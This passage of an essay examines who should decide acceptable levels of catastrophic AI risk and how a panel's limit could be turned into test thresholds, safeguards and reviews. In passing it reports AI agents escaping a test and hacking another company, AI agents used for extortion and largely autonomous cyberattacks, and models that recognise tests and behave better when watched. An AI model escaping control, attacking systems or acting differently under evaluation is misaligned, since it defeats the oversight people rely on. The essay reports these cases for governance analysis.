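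Legislators can also choose a red line instead of a threshold. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban the development of "superintelligence." Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by saying that laws are better than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Governments may not carry out the public's wishes on a single subject, which weakens their claim to set the level. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration refused to slow it. People vote for a candidate's whole programme, so a president can win while disagreeing with most voters about AI.

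That gap doesn't by itself make the government's decision illegitimate. A poll covers one issue and usually leaves out the trade-offs, while a government is also responsible for the economy and national security. Elections may also narrow the gap. Voters gave Democrats control of Congress in November, and the party's leaders have promised AI legislation, although one academic Newsweek interviewed expected the administration to veto it. But if catastrophic risks are growing within months, a correction that takes years may come too late.

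A statute will rarely give a number for acceptable risk, so officials will have to interpret a phrase such as "imminent catastrophic risk", as nuclear regulators did with the wording of their own statute. The officials' interpretation is easier to defend if they publish it, invite objections, and leave legislators free to change it.

### Experts and stakeholders

If good outcomes were all that mattered, specialists would be the obvious choice, because they know which safeguards fail and an expert committee could probably detect an incoherent limit faster than a parliament could. But in the 2024 survey, AI experts preferred panels that included companies, governments and civil society as well as experts.

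In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues against the general case for rule by those who know best. He grants that political questions have right answers and that some people know them better than others. But he argues that being right does not give anyone the authority to rule, just as a dinner guest who knows exactly what the host should eat has no right to choose the host's meal.

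Estlund argues that power over others needs a justification that no reasonable point of view would reject, and that people can always reasonably object to any particular choice of who counts as wise. Suppose a government let only people with doctorates in computer science vote on AI risk. They might know more, yet share some attitude that distorts their judgement in a way nobody has identified. This worry is realistic, since hopes for the technology were correlated with beliefs about its safety in Field's survey of AI experts.

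Estlund too rejects the coin toss, so he does not think every fair procedure is acceptable. He thinks democratic decisions have authority because they tend to do better than chance, and because everyone can see this without first agreeing on who is wise. Critics ask who decides which objections count as reasonable, and Estlund's answer may satisfy only people who already share his idea of what is reasonable.

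His argument also allows for expert bodies that answer to someone else. A parliament can hand a decision to a committee of engineers, as it can hand interest rates to a central bank, and take the power back later. The committee's right to decide then comes from the parliament, which chose it for its expertise. An expert panel that an AI company appoints has no comparable source of authority.

Stakeholder panels give seats to the affected groups so that decisions don't rely on expertise alone. This works well for a factory, where the neighbours and the workforce are easy to find. But everyone has a stake in a global catastrophe, so whoever hands out the seats has to choose which interests count. Most of the public has no organisation with staff who can attend every meeting, as companies and established campaign groups do.

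### Citizens chosen by lot

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang make the boldest claim for ordinary citizens. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they argue that companies and governments are caught in a stag hunt, a problem named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. The hunters would all rather have the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will go after a hare.

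A version with two AI developers shows the logic. The numbers are what one developer gains:

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 6 |

If the developer thinks its rival will slow down with probability q, slowing down is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 6, so slowing down is better when q is above 0.6. No government has to force the two developers to cooperate as long as each is confident enough that the other will slow down.

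Landemore and Tang say this confidence requires both verification and a witness all sides believe. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could supply the verification. But the companies bring in these evaluators and choose the thresholds they judge models against, so their reports cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The essay proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

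The objection to labs setting their own thresholds is convincing whatever one thinks of assemblies, because an evaluator can honestly report that a company met its limit when the limit was far too loose. It is less clear that the race is a stag hunt. If racing against a rival that has slowed down were worth 12 instead of 6, because the winner would dominate the market, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A developer would then be more eager to race the more it trusted its rival to slow down, and only penalties would help. Some officials in Washington and Beijing may well see the contest that way.

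An assembly also has advantages that do not depend on game theory. Its members don't need campaign donations or a second term, and lobbyists cannot cultivate them years ahead because nobody knows who will be selected.

Cambridge, Massachusetts tried something close to this in 1976, when Harvard wanted a laboratory for splicing genes and the mayor feared a plague. The city set up a review board that included a nun, an engineer and a public health nurse. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes months of hearings, after which the board allowed the research with safeguards much like those scientists had already proposed. The article credits these clear rules with attracting the biotechnology industry, though the presence of Harvard and MIT must have helped. The city manager appointed the board's members instead of choosing them by lottery, and its conclusions became law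 because the elected council adopted them.

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues against letting such a group decide for everyone else. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she observes that assembly members often change their minds because of what they hear. The rest of the population has heard none of it, so an assembly with real power would require them to defer blindly to strangers they can't vote out. This resembles Estlund's complaint, because a briefed assembly becomes a small group that claims to know better. Lafont thinks assemblies should inform public debate or challenge a majority, without replacing either.

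Supporters answer that people accept jury verdicts without hearing the evidence. But a jury decides a single case under a law that legislators wrote, whereas a panel on acceptable risk would in effect be writing the law. Irish voters have not always followed assemblies. In 2018 they ended a constitutional ban on abortion after an assembly recommended changing it. In 2024 they heavily rejected two amendments that had grown out of another assembly's work, although the government had altered the wording.

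The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* calls the combination of lotteries and deliberation the dominant approach in research on AI and democracy, and says it has inspired AI companies to fund their own studies. That should make organisers a little uneasy, because a company can thank an assembly for its report and send the members home. Trade unions, parties and protest movements remain, and can threaten a company's profits or a politician's re-election.

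### People abroad and people not yet born

Even a perfectly democratic decision in Washington would leave out about 96% of the people exposed to a global catastrophe. *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), a Eunews article by the campaign group Eumans, objects to letting a handful of companies and two governments set the terms for everyone. It also points out that under the proposal in Amodei's September essay, democratic countries could slow down only as far as America's lead over China permits. The level of risk a farmer in Kenya faces would then depend on a contest between two foreign powers.

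Some political theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Taken literally, this would give foreigners a vote on most national policies, since most affect somebody abroad. The principle is more plausible for risks that could kill people in every country and that no border control can stop.

No institution exists to act on an agreed level of risk. The Indian Express reports that twenty countries and the EU called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body, but the United States, China and India did not sign. An American official had told the UN Security Council that his government rejected any centralised international control. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, wrote that a global assembly was being set up, initially to discuss climate.

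In an assembly of 1,000 people that mirrored the world's population, about 178 members would come from India, 172 from China and 42 from the United States. These numbers follow from treating people equally, but they are one reason the American government would be unlikely to obey the result. Members from authoritarian countries might also not feel safe disagreeing with their own government.

*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published by Landemore in August 2026, proposes a quicker, three-tier plan in which people would revise an AI-written draft, first in online discussions and then in citizens' assemblies. Landemore wants the draft within months, broken down by region so that disagreements stay visible. National assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would feed into a final global assembly. Landemore wants the big AI companies to run the first tier because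 their products already reach so many people.

She concedes that a text from an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy, but she replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. The comparison is fair for the declaration of principles she proposes, but it is a poor defence of a risk limit, because a limit that is too loose could lead to a disaster that nobody can correct.

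The consultation would also depend on AI models to summarise what people said. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. She suggests having several models work together so that there is a record of their disagreements, but admits that a few companies would still control all of them.

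People who are not yet born cannot take part, but a government could appoint somebody to speak for them. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can make recommendations to public bodies but cannot overrule them. In 2015, the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to discuss its plans as if they were living in 2060. These residents favoured more ambitious and difficult projects than those who spoke as themselves.

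An advocate for future people should weigh the harms of delaying AI as well as its risks. Later generations would inherit any cures and wealth that AI produced, so a long delay could harm them. But a catastrophe could leave them a ruined world or prevent them from existing, and philosophers disagree about whether never existing is bad for anyone. An assembly can at least require a separate estimate of the effects on later generations and hear from people who disagree about how much those effects should count.

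### How much power does a consultation hand over?

Companies can describe very different exercises as public participation. Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Democracy Levels for AI*, offer a scale for telling them apart, based on how much of the decision a company or regulator gives up. Here it is with examples for a risk limit:

| Level | Who holds the power | What it would mean for a risk limit |
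|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company decides alone | Staff write the limit |
| 1 | A democratic process informs the company | An assembly suggests a limit and staff do as they like with it |
| 2 | The process decides by default | The assembly's limit applies unless the board overrules it by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| 3 | The process binds the company | The board cannot overrule the limit if it is feasible |
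| 4 | The company also commits to holding binding processes when set conditions arise | Each major new model triggers a fresh assembly |
| 5 | Democratic bodies control when and how processes happen | Assemblies also decide when to meet and what to consider |

A promise is not enough to move up the scale safely. Ovadya and colleagues look separately at the quality of the deliberation, the company's ability to hand over power, and whether outsiders know about the process and trust it. A process that represents people badly may do more harm at Level 3 than at Level 1, because at Level 3 its mistakes take effect.

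In Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 people helped to write principles for one of Anthropic's models. Ovadya and colleagues say this was arguably a move from Level 0 to Level 1, with a few aspects closer to Level 2, which seems about right. Participants could propose their own statements, and Anthropic published the results, so outsiders could compare the public's principles with the company's. But participants voted online without hearing from experts, and all of them were American. Anthropic chose the subject and the date, and kept complete control over what it adopted.

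The gain did not last. Landemore notes that Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, written by a small internal team with input from the model and a few outside experts. Consulting experts does not count as a democratic process in this scheme, so the new constitution belongs at Level 0. Landemore also advised OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, and says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. Both companies have shown that they can consult large numbers of people, but they have yet to show that they will let the results constrain them.

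A high level can also apply to only a narrow range of decisions. Ovadya and colleagues rate the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts, at Level 4 for the power Meta hands over in those cases, but at Level 1 for its recommendations on broader policy. Two of the eight co-authors worked at Meta, though the rating is not flattering to the company. The scale includes no guidance on when a decision deserves a higher level or whose citizens should take part, so a company could reach Level 5 on a question put only to people in its own country.

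### Which decisions suit an assembly?

Citizens are best suited to judging how much risk is worth accepting, and for whose benefit, because this calls for reflection on values and they can take several weekends over it. They are less suited to technical emergencies. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test and hacked into the company Hugging Face, engineers had to find out quickly how it had happened. A hundred people chosen by lot could not have helped much, and explaining the details to them might have spread knowledge of the flaw.

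An assembly could still set limits on an emergency response in advance. For example, it might decide that officials may suspend a model for two weeks without a hearing but need a judge's approval to extend the suspension. It could also help define a phrase such as "imminent catastrophic risk" before anyone has to apply it in an emergency.

Groups are also suited to reviewing what happened afterwards, because members would ask whether officials and companies kept to rules the public had accepted. They would have to guard against hindsight, since Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in 1988 that people judged the same medical decision more harshly when it had turned out badly. Reviewers could study what decision-makers knew at the time before learning the outcome, although they will probably have already seen it in the news.

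Choosing an assembly by lottery gives people a fair chance of a seat, but the people chosen may not represent the public. If 45% of the public would accept a certain limit, there is still about a 13% chance that at least 51 of 100 randomly chosen people would accept it. There is also a 13% chance that those 100 people would include no one from a group that makes up 2% of the population. Organisers can reserve places by age or region, but not for opinions they have not thought to measure. If an assembly's vote is close, a second assembly should therefore consider the question before the decision becomes law.

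*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans, chosen by lot, who would approve "constitutions" describing the values that AI models should follow. Members would first spend three months learning about AI. Experts in government and industry would compile the training materials, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would probably vet them. Three months is generous, but industry would be helping to teach the people who judge its work. An easy remedy would be to let critics write part of the materials and let members call their own witnesses.

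**Agenda.** Frazier's council would choose three constitutions from candidates submitted by AI companies, research groups and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. It could not draft its own. Choosing is quicker than drafting, and the petition route stops companies from controlling the whole list. But if every candidate assumed that development should continue, the council could not choose to stop it. Any panel on acceptable risk needs to be able to answer that no risk is acceptable.

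Panel members can decide what probability of a pathogen attack they would tolerate without seeing the recipe for the pathogen. They need an estimate of that probability, an account of the harm and benefits, and some reason to trust the people who produced the estimate. That trust is hard to establish when the evidence is secret. British courts face a similar problem in some national security cases, and use security-cleared lawyers who see the evidence and argue for the person who cannot. A panel could likewise pick cleared advisers from opposing camps, who would report whether the public summary was fair. Commercial secrecy is also an obstacle. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

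A citizens' assembly may have no power to bind governments. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then rejected some of them and weakened others. When the members met again in 2021, they rated the government's use of their work about 3 out of 10 on average. Landemore's global text would have no more legal force than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments cite and often violate. She expects that states defying it would damage their reputations and be excluded from joint research or supplies of chips.

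Under Frazier's proposal, federal agencies would buy only models that followed one of the approved constitutions, so a company could ignore the council if it gave up federal contracts. A government could attach a citizens' risk limit to its purchases in the same way, without waiting for a new criminal law. But a developer that sold nothing to the government could still endanger everyone else, so for catastrophic risks a legislature would eventually need to back the limit.

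## How would a panel's judgement enter a safety framework?

Suppose a legislature backs a citizens' limit for the whole AI industry, under which the chance that AI causes an event killing at least 1,000 people must not exceed 1 in 10,000 a year. An engineer deciding whether to release a model next month cannot test it against that limit. Other people first have to divide the limit among companies, work out which test results would indicate a breach, and decide what to do when the evidence is poor. These steps also involve value judgements, and if the panel doesn't make them, company staff will.

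### Dividing the limit

Suppose five developers make models powerful enough to contribute to such an event. Each developer's models could do so in three ways, by helping someone carry out a biological attack, by helping with a cyberattack, or by escaping the developer's control. Dividing the limit equally among these fifteen scenarios gives each one a limit of 1 in 150,000 a year.

This sum is slightly higher than the chance that at least one of the fifteen events happens, because two could happen in the same year. If the events are independent, the difference is about one part in 20,000 with risks this small. If one scenario tends to bring on another, the true chance is lower still, so the sum is a cautious estimate.

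Dividing a risk tolerance equally among scenarios is simple but hard to defend. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares a risk tolerance to a budget that a developer can divide among different capabilities. A company that wants to sell a better programming model could accept more risk of cyberattacks and less risk elsewhere, with experts advising on the expected benefits. But shifting risk from one scenario to another also changes who is likely to die, so a panel that dreads an engineered pandemic more than a sabotaged power grid should have a say in how the risk is divided.

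Dividing the limit between companies is harder. A sixth developer would cut everyone's share to 1 in 180,000. A small developer might not need its share, while the largest might struggle to stay within its own. Companies could trade shares, as they trade pollution permits, but then the richest could buy the right to impose most of the risk. A foreign developer that ignores the limit still adds to the total. If it created a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, it would exceed the whole limit by itself, leaving no share for the others.

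The list of scenarios is also bound to be incomplete. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A regulator could reserve part of the budget for dangers nobody has thought of. If it reserved a third, each listed scenario would get 1 in 225,000.

### From a limit to a test result

Campos and colleagues turn a risk tolerance into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, tracks how dangerous the model is becoming. A key control indicator, such as how often testers can trick the model into helping them, tracks how well the safeguards work. The developer sets paired thresholds, so that once a model reaches a given score, its safeguards must reach a given standard.

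A simplified version of the biological scenario shows how the pairs follow from the limit. Let N be the number of people or groups who try to use the model for an attack each year. Let s be the chance that an attempt with the model's full help kills at least 1,000 people, and b the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. When the result is small:

yearly risk = N × s × b

To keep the risk within a limit T, the safeguards must keep b at or below T / (N × s). Suppose that N is 20 and T is 1 in 150,000 (both figures are invented). Experts have watched novices attempt laboratory tasks with the model's help, and have judged what each score would mean for a real attack.

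| Tasks novices complete with the model's help | Chance that an unhindered attempt succeeds | Yearly risk without safeguards | Share of attempts that may get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500,000 | All |
| 40% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 30 |
| 70% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 3,000 |

If novices complete 40% of the tasks, the safeguards must stop at least 29 attempts in 30. Campos and colleagues say that a developer whose safeguards fall short must pause development until they are good enough. In the bottom row that could take a long time, because testers who wanted 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 3,000 attempts get through would need to make about 9,000 realistic attempts without success.

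The second column is the hardest to fill in. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi study, in which experts might decide which tasks a model would have to be able to do to raise a criminal gang's odds of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Those tasks would then make up a test whose scores correspond to real-world risk. In their example, which they say is fictional, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, needs a certain grade of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They admit that links between test scores and real-world risk are still difficult to establish.

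Errors also multiply along the chain. If N, s and b could each be ten times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. If the errors are independent, some would probably cancel, and a factor of about 50 is a more realistic estimate.

### Updating the estimate as evidence arrives

Most companies' thresholds for cyberattacks have no such chain behind them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds in the published frameworks. One of the most specific, from the company Magic, covers a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Testers could perhaps measure that reduction in cost, but the threshold includes no estimate of how many more attacks would succeed.

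Jackson and colleagues propose to fill the gap with Bayesian networks, which engineers already use to manage other kinds of risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which ones influence which. Each quantity has a table of probabilities that depend on the quantities pointing to it. Anyone who learns the value of one quantity can use the laws of probability to update the rest.

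Their case study is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. A small network with made-up numbers shows the principle. Suppose experts see a 20% chance that a new model makes phishing much more effective. The chance of a major breach this year is 4% if it does and 1% if it doesn't, so the overall chance is 1.6%. The model then passes a test that an effective model would pass 80% of the time and an ineffective one 20% of the time. This raises the chance that the model is effective to 50%, and the chance of a breach to 2.5%. Later the police report something that is three times as likely if the model is effective, which raises the two chances to 75% and 3.25%. If a panel had set a limit of 2%, the model would have crossed it at the test, before any crime.

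A network can combine test scores, incident reports and expert opinion, and its designers can see which guess affects the answer most. But it covers only the routes to harm that its designers thought to include. In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. A network drawn in the spring that assumed a person directed each stage of an attack would have needed redrawing by the autumn. Jackson and colleagues do not propose a definitive threshold, so a panel could still set the acceptable level of risk.

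### When the limit falls inside the range

Suppose the experts' estimates for one scenario run from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. The limit of 1 in 150,000 lies between them, so the developer could cite a serious estimate to justify either releasing the model or holding it back.

Real estimates can be even less precise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, which means models acting on aims their developers did not intend. It assesses how likely different kinds of misalignment are, how much harm they would do, and whether safeguards would stop them. This resembles the multiplication above, but with phrases such as "low" and "very unlikely" in place of numbers. On the UN climate panel's scale, "very unlikely" means anything below 10%, and 10% is 15,000 times the limit for one scenario.

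METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were still limited, not that the safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

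Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Even if correct, a verdict of "low, because the model is not capable enough" cannot be compared with 1 in 150,000, and it may not hold for the next model.

A record without major incidents is decent evidence against a common danger, but not against a rare one. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, partly because weeks of public use had brought no major incident. Even if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were as high as 1 in 10, there would be about a 99% chance of seeing none in six weeks.

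A regulator therefore needs a rule for choosing a figure from the range, and the choice matters a great deal.

| Figure the rule uses | Value | Compared with the limit of 1 in 150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 7 times lower |
| Middle of the range, counting in factors of ten | 1 in 32,000 | About 5 times higher |
| Average, if each tenfold band is equally likely | 1 in 7,000 | About 22 times higher |
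| Highest estimate | 1 in 1,000 | 150 times higher |

Only the first rule would allow the release. The average is well above the middle because the top of the range contributes most of the expected deaths. On the same assumption, there is still about a one in four chance that the true risk is within the limit, so the stricter rules will sometimes block a model that is safe enough.

**Safety margins.** A regulator could require the middle estimate to be well below the limit, and the EU's Code of Practice already asks companies to include a margin. A tenfold margin would lower the effective limit to 1 in 1.5 million, but that would not be enough here because the highest estimate is more than 30 times the middle one. A fixed margin also doesn't reward a company for studying the risk and narrowing the range. Comparing the top of the range with the limit does, but it tempts companies to report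 a narrower range than their evidence supports.

**Burden of proof.** This model stays in the laboratory if the developer must show that the risk is below the limit, but goes on sale if the regulator must show that the risk is above it. Putting the burden on the developer is normal for aircraft and medicines, and the developer usually knows more. But if nobody can show that any risk is below 1 in 150,000, this requirement amounts to a ban, which the panel may not have intended. Organisers should ask panellists what ought to happen when neither side can prove its case.

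**Capabilities and evidence.** Organisers could also leave out the tiny probabilities and describe a case. For example, they could ask whether a company should release a model if novices complete 40% of the laboratory tasks with its help and two of ten outside experts broke its safeguards within 100 hours. By varying the details, an analyst could infer the panel's rule for release, much as in a discrete choice experiment. Most people would probably find such questions easier, and engineers can check the answers against test results.

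The drawback is that a panellist's answer depends partly on a private guess about how often broken safeguards lead to attacks, so the answer again mixes facts and values. The tests may also become less reliable, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising tests than the previous version did.

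For dangers this rare, questions about evidence still seem the better basis for decisions about individual releases, with the numerical limit as a check. If a panel accepts evidence that implies a risk a thousand times its stated limit, its members need to reconsider both answers. Such a check would be useful now. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet. A panel's limit would let outsiders ask whether those safeguards are strong enough, not only whether they are stronger than OpenAI's earlier ones.

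### Limits on added risk

The panel in this example limited the industry's total risk, but many company thresholds limit only the risk a new model adds (marginal risk). These thresholds become a problem when the baseline for measuring marginal risk changes with every release.

Suppose each new model may add at most 1 in 150,000 to the yearly risk, measured against the models already on sale. If five developers each release three models a year, and the old ones stay in use, the industry's yearly risk can rise by 1 in 10,000 every year. After five years, the risk could be five times the panel's limit even though every company complied. Two rivals could release equally dangerous models in the same week, and each could truthfully say that its model added almost nothing because attackers could have used the other.

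Anthropic has tried to deal with this by reporting both the overall risk and the risk its own models add. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's Risk Reports are meant to state overall risk candidly, even where a model adds little to it. He adds that if safety requires what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry, then Anthropic falls short by its own account if it does any less.

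A regulator could fix the baseline at a date, such as the day the panel met, and let only a panel reset it. This would stop the drift, but it could also punish a careful developer for risks that others had already created. It seems better to use both marginal risk, which helps to decide which company should act, and total risk, which shows whether the industry is still within the limit. But no single company can measure the total. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered only one danger, AI agents acting outside their developers' control inside those companies, so it falls far short of an estimate for the whole industry.

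### Estimating low to stay under a limit

Once a limit is fixed, risk estimates can drift below it even if nobody lies. Campos and colleagues point out that staff at each level of management have incentives to pass on good news, so executives may hear only a small part of what they need to know about risk.

The dispute over how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research shows how a threshold can distort reporting. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of progress. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", without showing how close its estimate was to two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators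 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

Anthropic thought its central figure was more likely too high than too low, so the result is not evidence that it chose a low estimate on purpose. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either, and the answer was "no" only because 1.97 fell below the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the previous report, concluding in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low.

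Rules can reduce a company's temptation to underestimate risk. If safeguards tighten gradually as the estimate rises, a company gains little from an estimate just below a threshold. Outside evaluators can also make their own estimate before seeing the company's. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. It has begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, though METR could disclose whether the redactions affected its findings.

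A company can also stay under a limit by redefining the test. Anthropic's August report lists updates to its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Updates are often justified because early definitions prove crude. If a panel set the risk limit, the company could not change it but could still change the capability threshold used as a proxy for it. A regulator should have to approve changes to both.

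### A protocol

Organisers could put a panel's judgement into a framework in eleven steps. Researchers and governments have tried most of these steps on other subjects, but no one is known to have carried out all eleven in sequence for AI.

| Step | What happens | How far people have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Frame the question | Organisers define the harm, period, benefit, baseline and the option of waiting | Partly: researchers have tested wording effects, and surveys have asked about a few levels of AI risk |
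| 2. Separate facts from values | Experts estimate the risk, and the panel judges how much to accept | On West German energy policy, but not on an AI risk limit |
| 3. Choose the panel | A lottery selects members, balanced by attitudes to AI as well as by age and region | Well tested in citizens' assemblies |
| 4. Brief | Opposing experts present evidence, with pictures of small probabilities | Well tested, except where the main evidence is secret |
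| 5. Elicit | Members privately state limits and judge sample cases | Tested for medical treatments, mostly with much larger risks |
| 6. Discuss | Members talk in small groups with moderators | Well tested, though only a few experiments isolate the effect of moderation |
| 7. Elicit again | Members answer the same questions privately, then again months later | Well tested straight after discussion, less so months later |
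| 8. Combine | Organisers apply a rule they chose in advance, such as the median | Mathematicians have proved its properties, but nobody has used it for an AI risk limit |
| 9. Publish dissent | Organisers release every answer, with the minority's reasons and preferred limit | Common practice, with little evidence of its effect on decisions |
| 10. Decide | An accountable body adopts or rejects the limit, and specialists turn it into indicators and safeguard targets | Untested for AI |
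| 11. Review | Experts and panellists revisit their parts on fixed dates and after serious incidents | Routine for Oregon's health plan, untested for AI |

Framing the questions needs the most preparation, because the organisers have to ask for more than a number for acceptable risk. Panellists should also say whether some scenarios are worse than others with the same death toll, which end of an uncertain risk estimate should count, and who should carry the burden of proof. Pilot interviews would show which of these questions people understand.

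The tenth step is the weakest. If the accountable body departs from the panel's limit, it should explain why in writing, and the specialists should publish the chain of estimates that connects the limit to each test. Campos and colleagues advise developers to set tolerances and paired thresholds before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to weaken them. The panel should therefore start work before that run, since waiting until a model is ready to sell is too late.

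At the review, organisers should keep the two kinds of judgement separate. If a new test or an incident changes the estimated risk, experts can revise the indicators without changing the limit. The panel needs to meet again if the benefits have changed, if the harm turns out to be a kind its members never considered, or if the limit has expired. A company that wants the limit changed should be able to submit evidence to either group, but not to choose which group reconsiders.
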